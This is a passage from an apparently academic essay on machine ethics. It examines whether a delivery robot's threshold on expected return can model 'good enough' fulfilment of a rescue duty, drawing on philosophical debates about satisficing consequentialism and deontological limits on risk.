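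A threshold on expected return can also represent latitude, if it matches a limit in the duty itself, such as a deadline. It can represent an acceptable shortfall only by counting it as full performance. An agent that should compensate people when it falls slightly short therefore needs a separate record of what it left undone and whom that affects.

A test applied to one action at a time cannot show whether an agent complies on most occasions. Suppose the debtor posts 100 separate payments, each with a 95% chance of arriving. Each payment passes at τ = 0.9, but the chance that all 100 arrive is only about 0.6%. For a duty such as charity, where morality may require only helping often enough, the agent would have to keep count of how often it helps. It could do this with the targets that Dima and colleagues carry forward from step to step.

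The test doesn't catch errors of estimation because the robot compares τ with its own estimate rather than the true return. If a network rates an action at 0.65 when its true return is 0.55, a robot with τ = 0.6 is mistaken about its duty and has not approximately fulfilled it in any useful sense. A designer who knows how large the errors can get could add a safety margin. But the bridge-guarding network's errors reach 0.2, so the robot would need an estimate of 0.8 to be sure of a true return of 0.6, and the fastest rescue in the bridge example is worth only 0.729.

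## Is doing less than the best morally defensible?

A robot might rescue a drowning person late because it waited for a bystander or because it delivered its parcel first. Both rescues could meet the same fulfilment threshold, but only waiting for the bystander is an obvious excuse. Philosophers have argued since 1984 about whether someone who knowingly does less than the best needs an excuse.

### Good enough, but why not better?

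The argument began with two papers by Michael Slote and Philip Pettit, published together in 1984 under the title *Satisficing Consequentialism*. Consequentialism judges an act only by how good its consequences are, and its usual form requires the act with the best consequences. Slote borrowed the idea of satisficing from economics and proposed that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough, even when the agent could have done better.

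One of Slote's examples is a hotel manager who finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. The manager goes through the list of empty cottages, stops at the first one that is large enough and in good repair, and lets the family have it for free. A nicer cottage may be further down the list, but few people would say the manager did wrong.

Slote makes a similar claim about self-interest. Simon's house seller accepts a satisfactory price because nobody knows what the next buyer will offer. Slote thinks it can be reasonable to settle for less even when you know you could get more.

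Pettit replies that choosing less needs a reason. Suppose someone selling a house wants at least $15,000 and has two offers, $16,000 and $18,000, that are otherwise identical. The seller can defend taking $16,000 by saying that it is good enough, but $18,000 is good enough too, so this doesn't explain choosing the lower offer. Wanting a particular buyer to have the house would explain it.

The hotel manager has a reason of this kind, since reading the whole list takes time and the family is cold. Without that reason the example is much less convincing. If the manager had the keys to two empty cottages at hand and knew that one was warmer, it would be strange to give the family the colder one. Slote's example is a good defence of ending a search early, but a weak defence of choosing an option you already know to be worse.

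Tucker (2017) calls the agent in the other kind of case a *motivated submaximiser*. Such an agent turns down a better option because taking it would mean giving up something else that matters, for example by violating someone's rights. Tucker distinguishes this from satisficing and warns that both defenders and critics of satisficing easily confuse the two. The robot that waits at the bridge is a motivated submaximiser because it accepts a slower rescue to avoid pushing someone into the river.

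Moral philosophers usually defend doing less than the best for another reason, that the best act may demand too much of the agent. Turri, in *Satisficing*, gives the example of famine relief. Giving 50% of your income is better than giving 5%, but most people think that giving 5% isn't wrong. They regard the larger gift as *supererogatory*, or beyond what duty requires. Satisficing consequentialism makes room for such acts, unlike maximising consequentialism. Whether it also makes morality less demanding is disputed. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that satisficing and scalar consequentialism are no less demanding than maximising consequentialism.

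### Preventing something better

Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) raises a more serious problem. Suppose an act is right as long as at least 60 people get a meal. A lorry is bringing food for 100 people, and all of them will eat if you do nothing. Instead you let down its tyres, some of the food spoils, and only 70 people eat. Your act counts as right by this standard, even though it only left 30 people hungry.

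A higher standard only reduces the permitted damage. If at least 95 people have to eat, you may still spoil five of the 100 meals. A comparative standard has the same fault, because 70 meals is 70% of the best possible result and meets any threshold below 70%. Bradley calls such acts the gratuitous prevention of goodness, and shows that one version of satisficing after another permits them. The one version that does not permit them takes the agent's own sacrifice into account, and Bradley rejects it because it permits selfish acts that are plainly wrong.

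A satisficing standard can also permit killing. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), Slater describes a case by Tim Mulgan in which a runaway trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob, whose body will fall in front of it. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is 90% as good as using the sandbag, so a 90% standard permits it. Slater points out that a satisficer who permits shooting Bob cannot use the normal consequentialist defence of a killing, which is that it led to the best result.

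### A limit on effort

Jason Rogers (2010) answered Bradley with a version of satisficing that still sets a standard for outcomes but adds conditions to exclude gratuitous prevention. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), considers these additions inelegant and puts the limit somewhere else. Chappell's agent always has to do as much good as possible, but only within a limit on how much willpower morality can demand. An act A is permissible if and only if

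good done by A ≥ good done by B

for every alternative B that takes no more willpower than X or than A itself, whichever is greater. Chappell calls X the *effort ceiling*.

This rules out letting down the lorry's tyres, whatever the value of X, because leaving the lorry alone takes no more effort and feeds 30 more people. It also rules out shooting Bob if pushing the sandbag is no harder. Someone may do less good only if doing more would take extra willpower and exceed the ceiling.

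Chappell measures the burden in willpower instead of money or well-being because two equally expensive demands can differ in difficulty. Suppose that in one case you are asked to give away a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the other, you have already set up the same donation while sleepwalking and grown used to the idea in a dream, so you only have to refrain from cancelling it. You lose the same amount in both cases, but Chappell regards the second as less demanding because it takes less willpower.

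Chappell sets the ceiling at the effort a particular person must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others and so avoid blame. A selfish person has to make a great effort to behave decently, so their ceiling is high and their selfishness doesn't exempt them. If they become kinder and the same behaviour takes a quarter of the effort, their ceiling also falls to a quarter. Chappell still thinks there is most reason to do the best act, and uses the ceiling only to decide what is permissible.

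Slater has two objections. The milder one, from an earlier paper, is that Chappell's view is too strict with people who do more than they must. Suppose you could stay at home but decide to take your mother out to dinner. If her favourite restaurant would produce slightly more happiness than yours for the same effort, the rule forbids you to choose yours. Slater admits that a defender could call this a minor wrong.

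The second objection brings back the original problem. In a case by the philosopher Joe Horton, two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. Chappell's rule correctly forbids saving only one, because saving both takes no more effort. Slater changes the case so that the second child has a cold, which you would catch, making it very slightly harder to save both. If nobody could blame you for doing nothing, the effort ceiling is zero, and the rule compares saving one child only with options that take no more effort. Saving both takes slightly more, so the rule now permits saving only one.

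Chappell is committed to rejecting this result, having said that it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater considers several repairs:

- **Compare options that take roughly the same effort.** Suppose a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard but winces at £100. A gift of £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and each pound in between adds some small comfort. The donor then has to give £99 instead of £50, but need not give the last pound that would save the second child. If the donor must repeat the comparison after each increase, the demands can keep growing without limit.
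- **Forbid only choices that are significantly worse.** If "significantly" means a large fraction of the good, one death may not count when a thousand people are on the trolley, so the agent may shoot Bob. If it means a fixed amount, such as one life, donors have to keep giving for as long as a little more money would save another person.
- **Divide the extra good by the extra effort.** Slater finds this the most promising repair, but it gives the wrong answer for someone who hates Bob. Suppose reaching either the gun or the sandbag would cost the agent their legs, so that they may do nothing. If their hatred makes it extremely hard to go for the sandbag, the extra effort excuses them for shooting Bob instead.

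One could measure effort by what a typical person would find hard, so that hating Bob would no longer be an excuse. Slater replies that this would give up part of the appeal of Chappell's view, which was that it considered how hard a demand is for the person who faces it. The case of the child with a cold seems more damaging than the case of Bob, since it needs only a small difference in effort and no unusual hatred.

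### An agent that finds nothing difficult

A delivery robot has no willpower to exhaust. Moving onto the bridge is no harder for it than standing still, so every option takes zero effort and none exceeds the effort ceiling. Chappell's rule then requires the act that does the most good.

Chappell accepts this consequence for people. In one of the paper's examples, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and attachments, and he can save either his best friend or five strangers. In this state, which Chappell calls "coldly robotic", he would find it easy to save the five, though he knows he will grieve for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. Chappell thinks Adam has to save the five if that is morally best. Readers who disagree can count losses of well-being as burdens too, which Chappell allows but does not favour. Adam's later suffering would then help justify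 saving his friend. A robot that suffers nothing would still lack this justification for doing less than the best.

Chappell's rule doesn't require the robot to carry out the fastest possible rescue, because the rule is based on everyone's good, including the bystander's. The robot's action value includes only the reward for the rescue. If a short wait does the drowning person little harm and saves the bystander from falling in, waiting may be the best act overall, even if it isn't the best rescue.

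Chappell thinks the most serious objection to the view is that it seems to forbid personal projects such as training for a marathon, since the same effort could nearly always do more good elsewhere. Chappell tentatively answers that people would find it very hard to give up all such projects for life, but accepts that anyone who really found it just as easy to spend every effort on moral goals ought to do so. A robot would be in that position, so the rule has the awkward implication that it should stop delivering parcels whenever it could do more good by patrolling the river. The agent with the combined reward came close to this when it went to the place where people fall in and waited.

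Rescues do burden the robot's owner and customers, and a company might reasonably object if its robots spent most of the day on rescues and hardly delivered anything. This objection supports limiting how often a robot has to leave its work, perhaps by sharing rescues among several robots. It does little to justify a slower rescue once the robot has set off, because saving the company a few seconds is a poor reason to leave someone in the water longer.

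Simon's original reason for satisficing, that searching for the best option takes time and effort, does apply to machines. A robot that spent a minute comparing routes while someone was drowning would be making a mistake. However, Dargasz's rescue network estimates the value of every available action before the robot moves, so choosing an action with a lower estimate saves no time.

### The parcel first

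A conflict with another duty is therefore the best reason for a robot to accept a slower rescue. Dargasz intended the threshold for such conflicts, and they supply the reason Pettit demands. This use of the threshold also fits *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, which defends satisficing because some reasons for acting do not involve maximising value of any sort. The rule against pushing can be such a reason, because it forbids the robot to push anyone but does not require it to produce as much good as possible.

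The formula, however, does not require a reason for doing less than the best. Suppose the bridge is clear and the shortest way to the person in the water takes six steps. A longer way takes eight steps and passes the delivery address. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are 0.590 and 0.478, so both routes fulfil the duty to rescue if the threshold τ is 0.45. If the robot picks the action that is best for the delivery among those that meet the threshold, it drops off the parcel before rescuing the person.

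The formula also permits a version of Bradley's sabotage. Suppose a passer-by is about to pull the swimmer out, and the robot's delivery route runs between them. If the robot stands still, the passer-by rescues the swimmer on the next step and the return is 1, since Dargasz's reward depends only on whether anyone is still in the water. If the robot drives through, it blocks the passer-by and has to complete the rescue itself on the fifth step, for a return of 0.656. With τ = 0.6, driving through fulfils the duty to rescue, even though the swimmer would have been safe sooner without the robot.

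Both cases can be excluded by writing Dargasz's reason into the test. An action would fulfil the duty to rescue if it has the highest action value of all the available actions, or if it meets these conditions:

1. It breaks no constraint that applies in the situation.
2. No other action that breaks no constraint has a higher action value for the rescue.
3. Its action value is above τ.

The robot must then choose the fastest rescue that the constraints allow. As in Chappell's structure, the agent maximises within limits, but here the limits protect the bystander instead of sparing the agent effort. The table compares the two tests at τ = 0.45, using the earlier example for the bridge.

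| Situation | Action | Expected return | Fulfils rescue duty under the original formula? | Fulfils rescue duty with the extra conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander in the way | Go at once and push | 0.729 | Yes | Yes |
| Bystander in the way | Wait one step | 0.656 | Yes | Yes |
| Bystander in the way | Step away and come back | 0.590 | Yes | No |
| Bridge clear | Take the shortest route | 0.590 | Yes | Yes |
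| Bridge clear | Deliver the parcel on the way | 0.478 | Yes | No |

With the bystander in the way, the robot still waits, because going at once breaks the rule against pushing.

Even with the extra conditions, the robot can still wait forever if the bystander never moves, because waiting remains the fastest permissible start to a rescue. The conditions also treat every constraint as an equally good reason for delay. If the robot has learned not to drive over flower beds, it may take a detour around one while someone is in the water, as long as the return stays above τ. The ranking won't prevent this, because the robot detects no conflict between the duties. A designer could set a separate threshold for each constraint, so that the robot may delay a rescue much longer to avoid pushing someone than to avoid crushing flowers.

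Dargasz also sketches a way to rule out needless delay by ranking three duties. The robot's first priority is to rescue people before they drown, its second is to avoid pushing anyone, and its third is to rescue people as quickly as possible. If there is time to spare and someone is on the bridge, the second duty outweighs the third and the robot waits. If the bridge is clear, nothing outweighs the third duty, so the robot has to hurry to the rescue before delivering the parcel.

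Both solutions rule out the detour even when it is harmless, which Dargasz does not want. Dargasz expects many people to reject a detour for a parcel while someone is drowning. But if the person is merely stuck, Dargasz thinks the robot presumably *ought* to take the detour. Dargasz bases this view on the assumption that designers want robots that do their jobs in a morally acceptable way, not necessarily ones that always do what is morally best.

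The original formula does not capture this distinction either. If a drowning person is sure to stay afloat for 15 steps, an eight-step rescue has the same expected return as it would if the person were only stuck and could not drown. The formula therefore permits a detour in both cases or in neither. But if the robot misjudges the time or meets an obstacle, the drowning person could die, while the stuck person would only wait longer.

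Allowing only the harmless detour would require a rule under which the delivery counts as a reason when nobody is in danger. Dargasz suggests extending the reason theory in this way so that a judge can teach the robot when its job may come before a moral duty. The judge could then also distinguish between parcels, since an urgent delivery of medicine is a much better reason to leave someone standing in a river than a delivery of shoes. However, philosophers disagree about whether moral and practical requirements can be weighed against each other.

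## How likely must fulfilment be?

An agent that can rarely be certain of fulfilling a duty needs a standard for how much risk of breaking it is acceptable. A robot that drops off a parcel on its way to a rescue risks somebody's life, as does one that waits a step at the bridge. Even the strict robot, which sets off at once, may arrive too late.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for *deontology*, theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. The problem is hardest for *absolutists*, who hold that no benefit can justify breaking certain duties.

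### From no risk to some risk

An absolutist who forbids every act that might break a duty would have to forbid driving a friend to the airport, because it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). Almost anything you do might also break a promise you made long ago and forgot. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, concludes that under this rule an absolute duty to keep promises would make every act wrong.

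A milder rule would tell agents always to take the least risky act. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people who follow this rule, who must "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". A rule that forbids only acts certain to break a duty is too permissive, because almost nothing is certain and the duty would hardly ever apply.

Two options remain. The first is to set a limit on risk, so that if the chance of breaking the duty is above, say, 5%, the act is wrong whatever its benefits, and below 5% the benefits may justify it. The second is to weigh risk against benefit at every level of risk. Absolutists are wary of the second option because a large enough benefit could then justify even a certain violation, so a limit looks like the natural compromise for them.

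Critics call any such limit arbitrary. Why 5% and not 4%? Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive one. You have a ticket for a big game this afternoon, but you dimly remember promising to help your friend Petunia paint her house, and you cannot reach her to ask. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is the best result and breaking one the worst. In between, going to the game is better than painting if you promised nothing. If p is the probability that you promised, these are the chances of doing at least as well as each result:

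| Result at least as good as | If you paint | If you go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | p | 0 |
| Seeing the game, having promised nothing | p | 1 − p |
| Painting, having promised nothing | 1 | 1 − p |
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |

When p is 0.5 or more, painting is at least as good a bet as going to the game in every row and a better one in some. Decision theorists say that painting then *stochastically dominates* going to the game, and choosing a dominated option is hard to justify. When p is below 0.5, the game is the better bet in the second row, so the argument no longer applies. The threshold falls to 0.4 if there is also a one in three chance that your team loses and spoils the afternoon.

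This derivation supports a limit, but a very lenient one rather than 5%. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and therefore treats the result as the least caution a deontologist must show, leaving room for stricter limits on other grounds.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a more serious objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot the skier first. You believe you should kill a deliberate attacker to protect others, but must never kill someone who endangers others unknowingly. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately or unknowingly.

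To put illustrative numbers on the case, let the limit be 5%, and let each skier have a 3% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot the first skier, since 3% is below the limit, and you may shoot the second for the same reason. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591

or 5.91%, so you may not shoot both. Looking at each shot separately seems to avoid the contradiction, until we suppose that you are such a good shot that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a risk of 5.91% and breaks the limit. It would be strange if you could shoot them both with two bullets but not with one.

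The limit violates Huemer's principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when a bomb disposal officer can disarm a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because cutting the red wire is right only if the officer doesn't cut the blue one. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

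With more acts the gap widens quickly. If each act has an independent risk r, the chance of at least one violation in n acts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a risk of 1%:

| Number of acts | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A machine's risks are often not independent. Suppose a robot's camera has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it fail to detect anyone, and otherwise works perfectly. Over a hundred crossings with that camera, the chance of at least one violation is only 1%, but if the fault is there, all hundred crossings go wrong. The expected number of violations is therefore one, the same as if each crossing carried an independent 1% risk. The chance of at least one violation depends on how the risks are connected, but the expected number does not.

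Repetition can also help an agent to fulfil a duty. Suppose that a rescue attempt counts only if it has at least a 70% chance of success, and the robot has two lifebelts to throw, each with a 50% chance of reaching the swimmer. Neither throw meets the threshold alone, but together they succeed 75% of the time. Huemer describes a similar case, in which a donor could support two struggling artists and neither is quite likely enough to produce a masterpiece. The action value that Dargasz uses solves only part of this problem. It includes what the robot will do next, so without discounting, the first throw is worth 0.75 and meets the threshold. If it misses, the second throw is worth only 0.5 and falls below the threshold.

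### A limit on the whole series

One response to the skier case is to apply the limit to all of the agent's actions together. The agent may then shoot either skier, but after shooting one, may not shoot the other.

Huemer thinks this is plausible for two acts but hopeless for many. Suppose the limit is 5%, and courts that must never knowingly punish the innocent convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that limit, or one in 20,000. This standard is far stricter than any real court's. Yet if each conviction carried that much risk, the total risk would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction, and the courts would have to close.

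It is also unclear whose acts should count. If a jury has to include the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If it counts only its own members' past verdicts, whether a defendant is convicted may depend on who is on the jury. Huemer imagines one jury that needs to be 95% sure of guilt and another that needs to be 99% sure, because it has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence. Tarsney raises the same objection to a lifetime "moral risk budget", which would forbid one person to take a risk that another may take, only because the first has used more of their budget.

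### One person at a time

Two defences of limits appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2008. Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* supports a version of the threshold view. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, bases the limit on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 3% risk of being wrongly killed, but neither can object to the 5.91% risk that at least one of them is wrongly killed, because no individual faces that risk. On this view, you may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two.

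This also explains why a criminal court can be acceptable even though it will certainly punish some innocent people, since each innocent person faces only a small risk. But the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. A robot that crosses the bridge once a day, with a 0.01% chance each time of pushing a particular resident, exposes that resident to a risk of about 3.6% over a year.

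Assessing each person separately can also favour the wrong act. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. The limit is 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected number of innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
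| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only the first tactic breaks the limit, so a soldier who had to choose between the first and the third would have to destroy a city. In Tenenbaum's (2017) *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, driving to a shop for running shoes would release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each individual's risk is about one in seven billion, which is less than a passenger's normal risk in a car, but it would still be wrong to go. A limit on the risk to each person is a good protection against loading risk onto one individual, but it cannot be the only limit.

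### One choice at a time

Tarsney keeps the limit but denies that it applies to a series of choices. Deontologists already hold that you may not commit one violation to prevent others, even your own. For example, you may not tell a lie now to avoid telling five later. If duties apply to each choice separately, then a series is permissible whenever every choice in it is, regardless of any calculation for the series as a whole.

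The case where one bullet would kill both skiers is harder. Tarsney replies that you still make two choices, one about each skier, and carry them out with one movement. You could likewise tell a friend a white lie and steal from a company by pressing one button. But if you can only kill both skiers or neither, you make just one choice, and its risk exceeds the limit. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very hard to believe but accepts it as the least bad option for an absolutist.

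Tarsney builds a chain of cases to show how few alternatives there are. It starts from the premise that an agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people for certain. If so, a thousand agents may each do this once, and one agent may do it a thousand times, whether over a lifetime, all at once, or by pressing a master button. In the next case, only the master button exists. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally the agent knows their names. Anyone who accepts every step must allow the agent to kill ten known people to save 10,000, and is no longer an absolutist. Tarsney stops at the step where only the master button exists.

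This answer is a problem for machines because it depends on how choices are counted. A person deliberates about one skier and then the other, whereas a robot selects an action at every time step. Its designer could replace all these selections with a single choice of policy before deployment. The answer would then change even though the robot's movements stayed the same.

### When repetition makes a different act

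Tenenbaum rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that morality accounts for risk by multiplying the weight of a wrong by its probability. Investors have reason to multiply because they aim to make as much money as possible. But someone who refuses to lie because they respect others is not trying to produce as much respect as possible, so multiplying weight by probability does not measure anything the duty is about. Tenenbaum also counts limits on the probability of a wrong as a form of multiplication if they are lower for more serious wrongs.

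On Tenenbaum's view, risk matters because it changes the kind of act you perform. Killing, endangering and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, each with its own rule. For instance, you may never kill, may endanger a life only for the sake of something very important, and may impose trivial risks for small benefits. Probability alone doesn't determine the kind of act. Tenenbaum claims to be a poor driver and a far worse shot, so driving someone home might be more likely to kill them than firing a few bullets at them from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering them.

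Repetition can change the kind of act too. Suppose you take your dog to work, where a colleague you can't identify is dangerously allergic to dogs. The dog could harm this colleague only if you all got stuck in the lift together, which is so unlikely that you may bring it. Then you become the lift operator and ride up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, and Tenenbaum thinks each is still permissible but bringing the dog every day is not. You could call an accident on a rare visit a tragic coincidence, but not one after months in the lift, because it was likely to happen eventually.

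Tenenbaum therefore accepts that permissible acts can add up to an impermissible series, a result that Jackson and Smith found absurd. This is convincing for the lift, where the operator takes on a routine and can foresee where it leads. It helps less with the skiers, since two shots hardly make a routine. For that case, Tenenbaum relies on knowledge instead, and holds that you may shoot a skier only if you know that the skier is an attacker. It is uncertain whether you can know this with a 3% doubt.

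A program needs a test for "endanger", and that test will probably reintroduce a numerical threshold. Tenenbaum's account is still useful to a designer because it identifies what to assess. A delivery robot is in the lift operator's position from its first day: its owner knows that it will cross the bridge repeatedly, and so can't excuse the hundredth crossing as though it were the only one.

The account also gives some support to thresholds on fulfilment. In one example, three people are drowning in each of two bays, and you have a 98% chance of reaching one bay in time and a 97% chance of reaching the other. Tenenbaum thinks you may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance. Dargasz's strict robot would have to go to the bay where it estimates a higher chance of success, but a robot that needs only a 95% chance could toss the coin.

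### Weighing risk against benefit

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute duties. If a violation that is sure to happen has moral weight W, a probability p of that violation has weight p × W. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as failing to save 100 people. A 3% chance of killing one is then as bad as failing to save 3 people, while shooting the skier saves ten. Shooting both skiers is as bad as failing to save 6 people and saves 20. The paradox disappears because the weights of the risks add up, so two acts that are each worth the risk are also worth it together.

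The drawback is that killing someone with certainty becomes permissible when it saves more than 100 people. Huemer sees no evidence for the stricter view. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar (2018) also prefers decision theory to limits, and argues that a standard for killing modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt faces insurmountable obstacles.

By capping the value of doing good, absolutists can weigh risks and still forbid any act that is certain to break an absolute prohibition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one.

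Lee-Stronach defends this kind of rule in *Morality, Uncertainty* and proves that no fixed limit on the riskiness of an act can at once give a verdict in every case, allow some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to be wrong, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Fixed limits also fail when every option exceeds them, because they forbid a 6% risk and a 60% risk equally. Capping the value of doing good avoids these problems, and Lee-Stronach gives a moral reason for the cap. The happiness you bring others by torturing a child is worth less because of how you achieved it.

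However, a cap has to cover some period. Suppose two acts each do good worth nearly 100, and each carries a 6% risk of killing someone, which counts as −60. Each act is clearly permissible when assessed alone, but the pair is forbidden, because the good is still worth at most 100 in total while the risks add up to −120. An agent that applies the cap to each act separately can therefore do both acts one after the other, even though it may not do them together. The same is true under a simple limit.

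### Per step, per delivery or per deployment

A robot's designer has to choose the period explicitly. Suppose the robot takes 20 risky steps on each delivery and makes 1,000 deliveries in its lifetime. The table shows what a 5% limit allows if the risks are independent, equal at every step, and as high as the limit permits.

| The limit applies to | Risk at each step | Chance of a violation in one delivery | Chance of a violation in the whole deployment | Expected violations in the whole deployment |
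|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| Each delivery | 0.26% | 5% | Almost 100% | 51 |
| The whole deployment | 0.00026% | 0.005% | 5% | 0.05 |

A limit per step is easy to program but has little moral meaning. Dargasz's shield allows any step with an estimated risk of up to 80%, so it could allow two successive moves with a 70% risk each and a combined risk of 91%. The length of a step is also a technical choice. If an engineer makes the robot decide twice as often and nothing else changes for the people on the bridge, the same limit per step allows roughly twice as much risk per minute.

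A delivery is a better unit, since each one is an occasion on which the robot might meet and harm someone. The limit then has to cover the whole delivery, and the robot needs a record of the risk it has already taken. Otherwise it allows itself another 5% risk at every step, like the robot that keeps waiting at the bridge.

Only a limit on the whole deployment controls the total risk, but a robot that enforced this limit while working would run into the problem of the juries. After a risky month, it would have to refuse a crossing that an identical new robot could make, and its owner could restore the full allowance by replacing it. It makes more sense to set the total before deployment and derive from it a constant limit for each delivery. For a total of 5% over 1,000 deliveries, that limit is about one in 19,500.

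A limit on the chance of any violation becomes too strict for a very large fleet. Over a million deliveries, a 5% limit would allow each delivery a risk of only about one in 19.5 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about governments, which could not run courts or permit new technologies if they had to keep the chance of ever harming an innocent person below a fixed level. A limit on the expected number of violations per thousand deliveries stays the same as the fleet grows, and it doesn't require the risks to be independent.

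A risk that is low on average can still be unfairly distributed. The encyclopedia quotes Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Someone who crosses the bridge every day and never orders a parcel could fairly object to bearing most of the risk. The proposal of Aboodi and colleagues is most useful here as a second limit, on each person's total risk over, say, a year.

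Whatever the period, the limit must apply to the combined probability of all the ways of breaking a duty. Barrington imagines two commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. Both commanders ignore any possibility less likely than 0.3%. If the first missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so the first commander is not allowed to fire. If the second went astray, it would hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 civilians, and each possibility has a probability of 0.2%. The second commander ignores both and fires. A robot could make the same mistake if it checked the risk of pushing someone off the left side of the bridge separately from the risk of pushing someone off the right.

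### Chance of violation and expected return

If only complete fulfilment earns a reward and nothing is discounted, a threshold on expected return is a minimum probability of fulfilment, as the case of the debtor who posts the cash showed. A threshold of 0.95 is then the same test as a 5% limit on the chance of violation. Otherwise, the two tests can give different results.

Suppose two people are drowning and a robot earns 1 for each rescue. One plan is certain to save exactly one of them. The other has an even chance of saving both or neither. Both plans have an expected return of 1, so no threshold on expected return can distinguish them. A limit on the chance of violating the duty can, but which plan it favours depends on the duty. If the duty is to let no one drown, it favours the second plan, because the first is certain to let someone drown. If the duty is to avoid losing both people,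 it favours the first, which always saves one. To set such a limit, the designer must therefore state what counts as a violation, which the expected return does not specify.

Discounting also makes a threshold on expected return differ from a limit on the chance of violation. If the robot receives a penalty of 1 for pushing someone and the discount factor is 0.9, a 1% risk of a push on the next step lowers its expected return by 0.01, while a push that is certain to happen on the 50th step lowers it by less than 0.006. The certain push is therefore the smaller problem when measured by expected return, but it counts as a 100% chance of violation under a limit that covers the whole delivery.

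Expected return accounts for severity better than a limit on probability does. In one of Barrington's examples, a man called Gary needs a car to get to work. Suppose a safe car has a 0.01% chance of killing one person. Another car has the same chance of crashing, but its battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, so a crash would kill billions. A 0.1% limit on the chance of killing anyone would allow Gary to take either car. Barrington's own theory, *filtered maximization*, gives each outcome a "duty value" that is lower for worse violations. It rules out every act whose expected duty value is too low, then picks the act with the highest expected value from the rest. If each death counts as −1 and the limit is −0.001, the safe car scores −0.0001 and passes, while the nuclear car scores hundreds of thousands below zero and is ruled out.

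The filter in this theory closely resembles Dargasz's threshold, since both compare an expected value with a fixed minimum. The filter also has the same weakness if an agent applies it to one act at a time. Two acts that each score −0.0006 would pass, but they would fail if assessed as a single act scoring −0.0012.

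## Does the threshold make the agent a consequentialist?

Barrington offers the filter on expected value as a theory for deontologists. Dargasz is more wary of such tests and warns that redefining fulfilment as "good enough" risks imposing "a consequentialist mode of rationality" on the agent's moral reasoning, which the people who teach the agent may not accept.

The warning matters because the reason theory was supposed to let judges of any moral outlook teach the robot. Dargasz objects to teaching ethics purely by reward on the grounds that it suits only consequentialism.

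*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, counts a system as deontological if its designers wrote down rules or norms, even if it maximises a utility function. Otherwise, the system counts as consequentialist by default. By that criterion, Dargasz's robot is deontological with or without a threshold, so the label does not settle the question. It is more useful to ask which consequentialist ideas the threshold introduces.

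### Three consequentialist ideas

A critic of the threshold could be objecting to any of these:

- Expected outcomes decide whether an act is right.
- A single scale can measure different kinds of outcome.
- A gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

A robot with a separate threshold for each duty evaluates rescues by their expected outcomes, since whether waiting fulfils the duty depends on what will probably happen next. But outcomes do not decide everything, because the duty arises from the fact that someone is drowning, and the judge sets its rank.

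The robot weighs outcomes on a single scale only within one duty, where a faster route can make up for a higher risk of failure. But no return from a rescue can make up for a push, because the robot never adds the two together.

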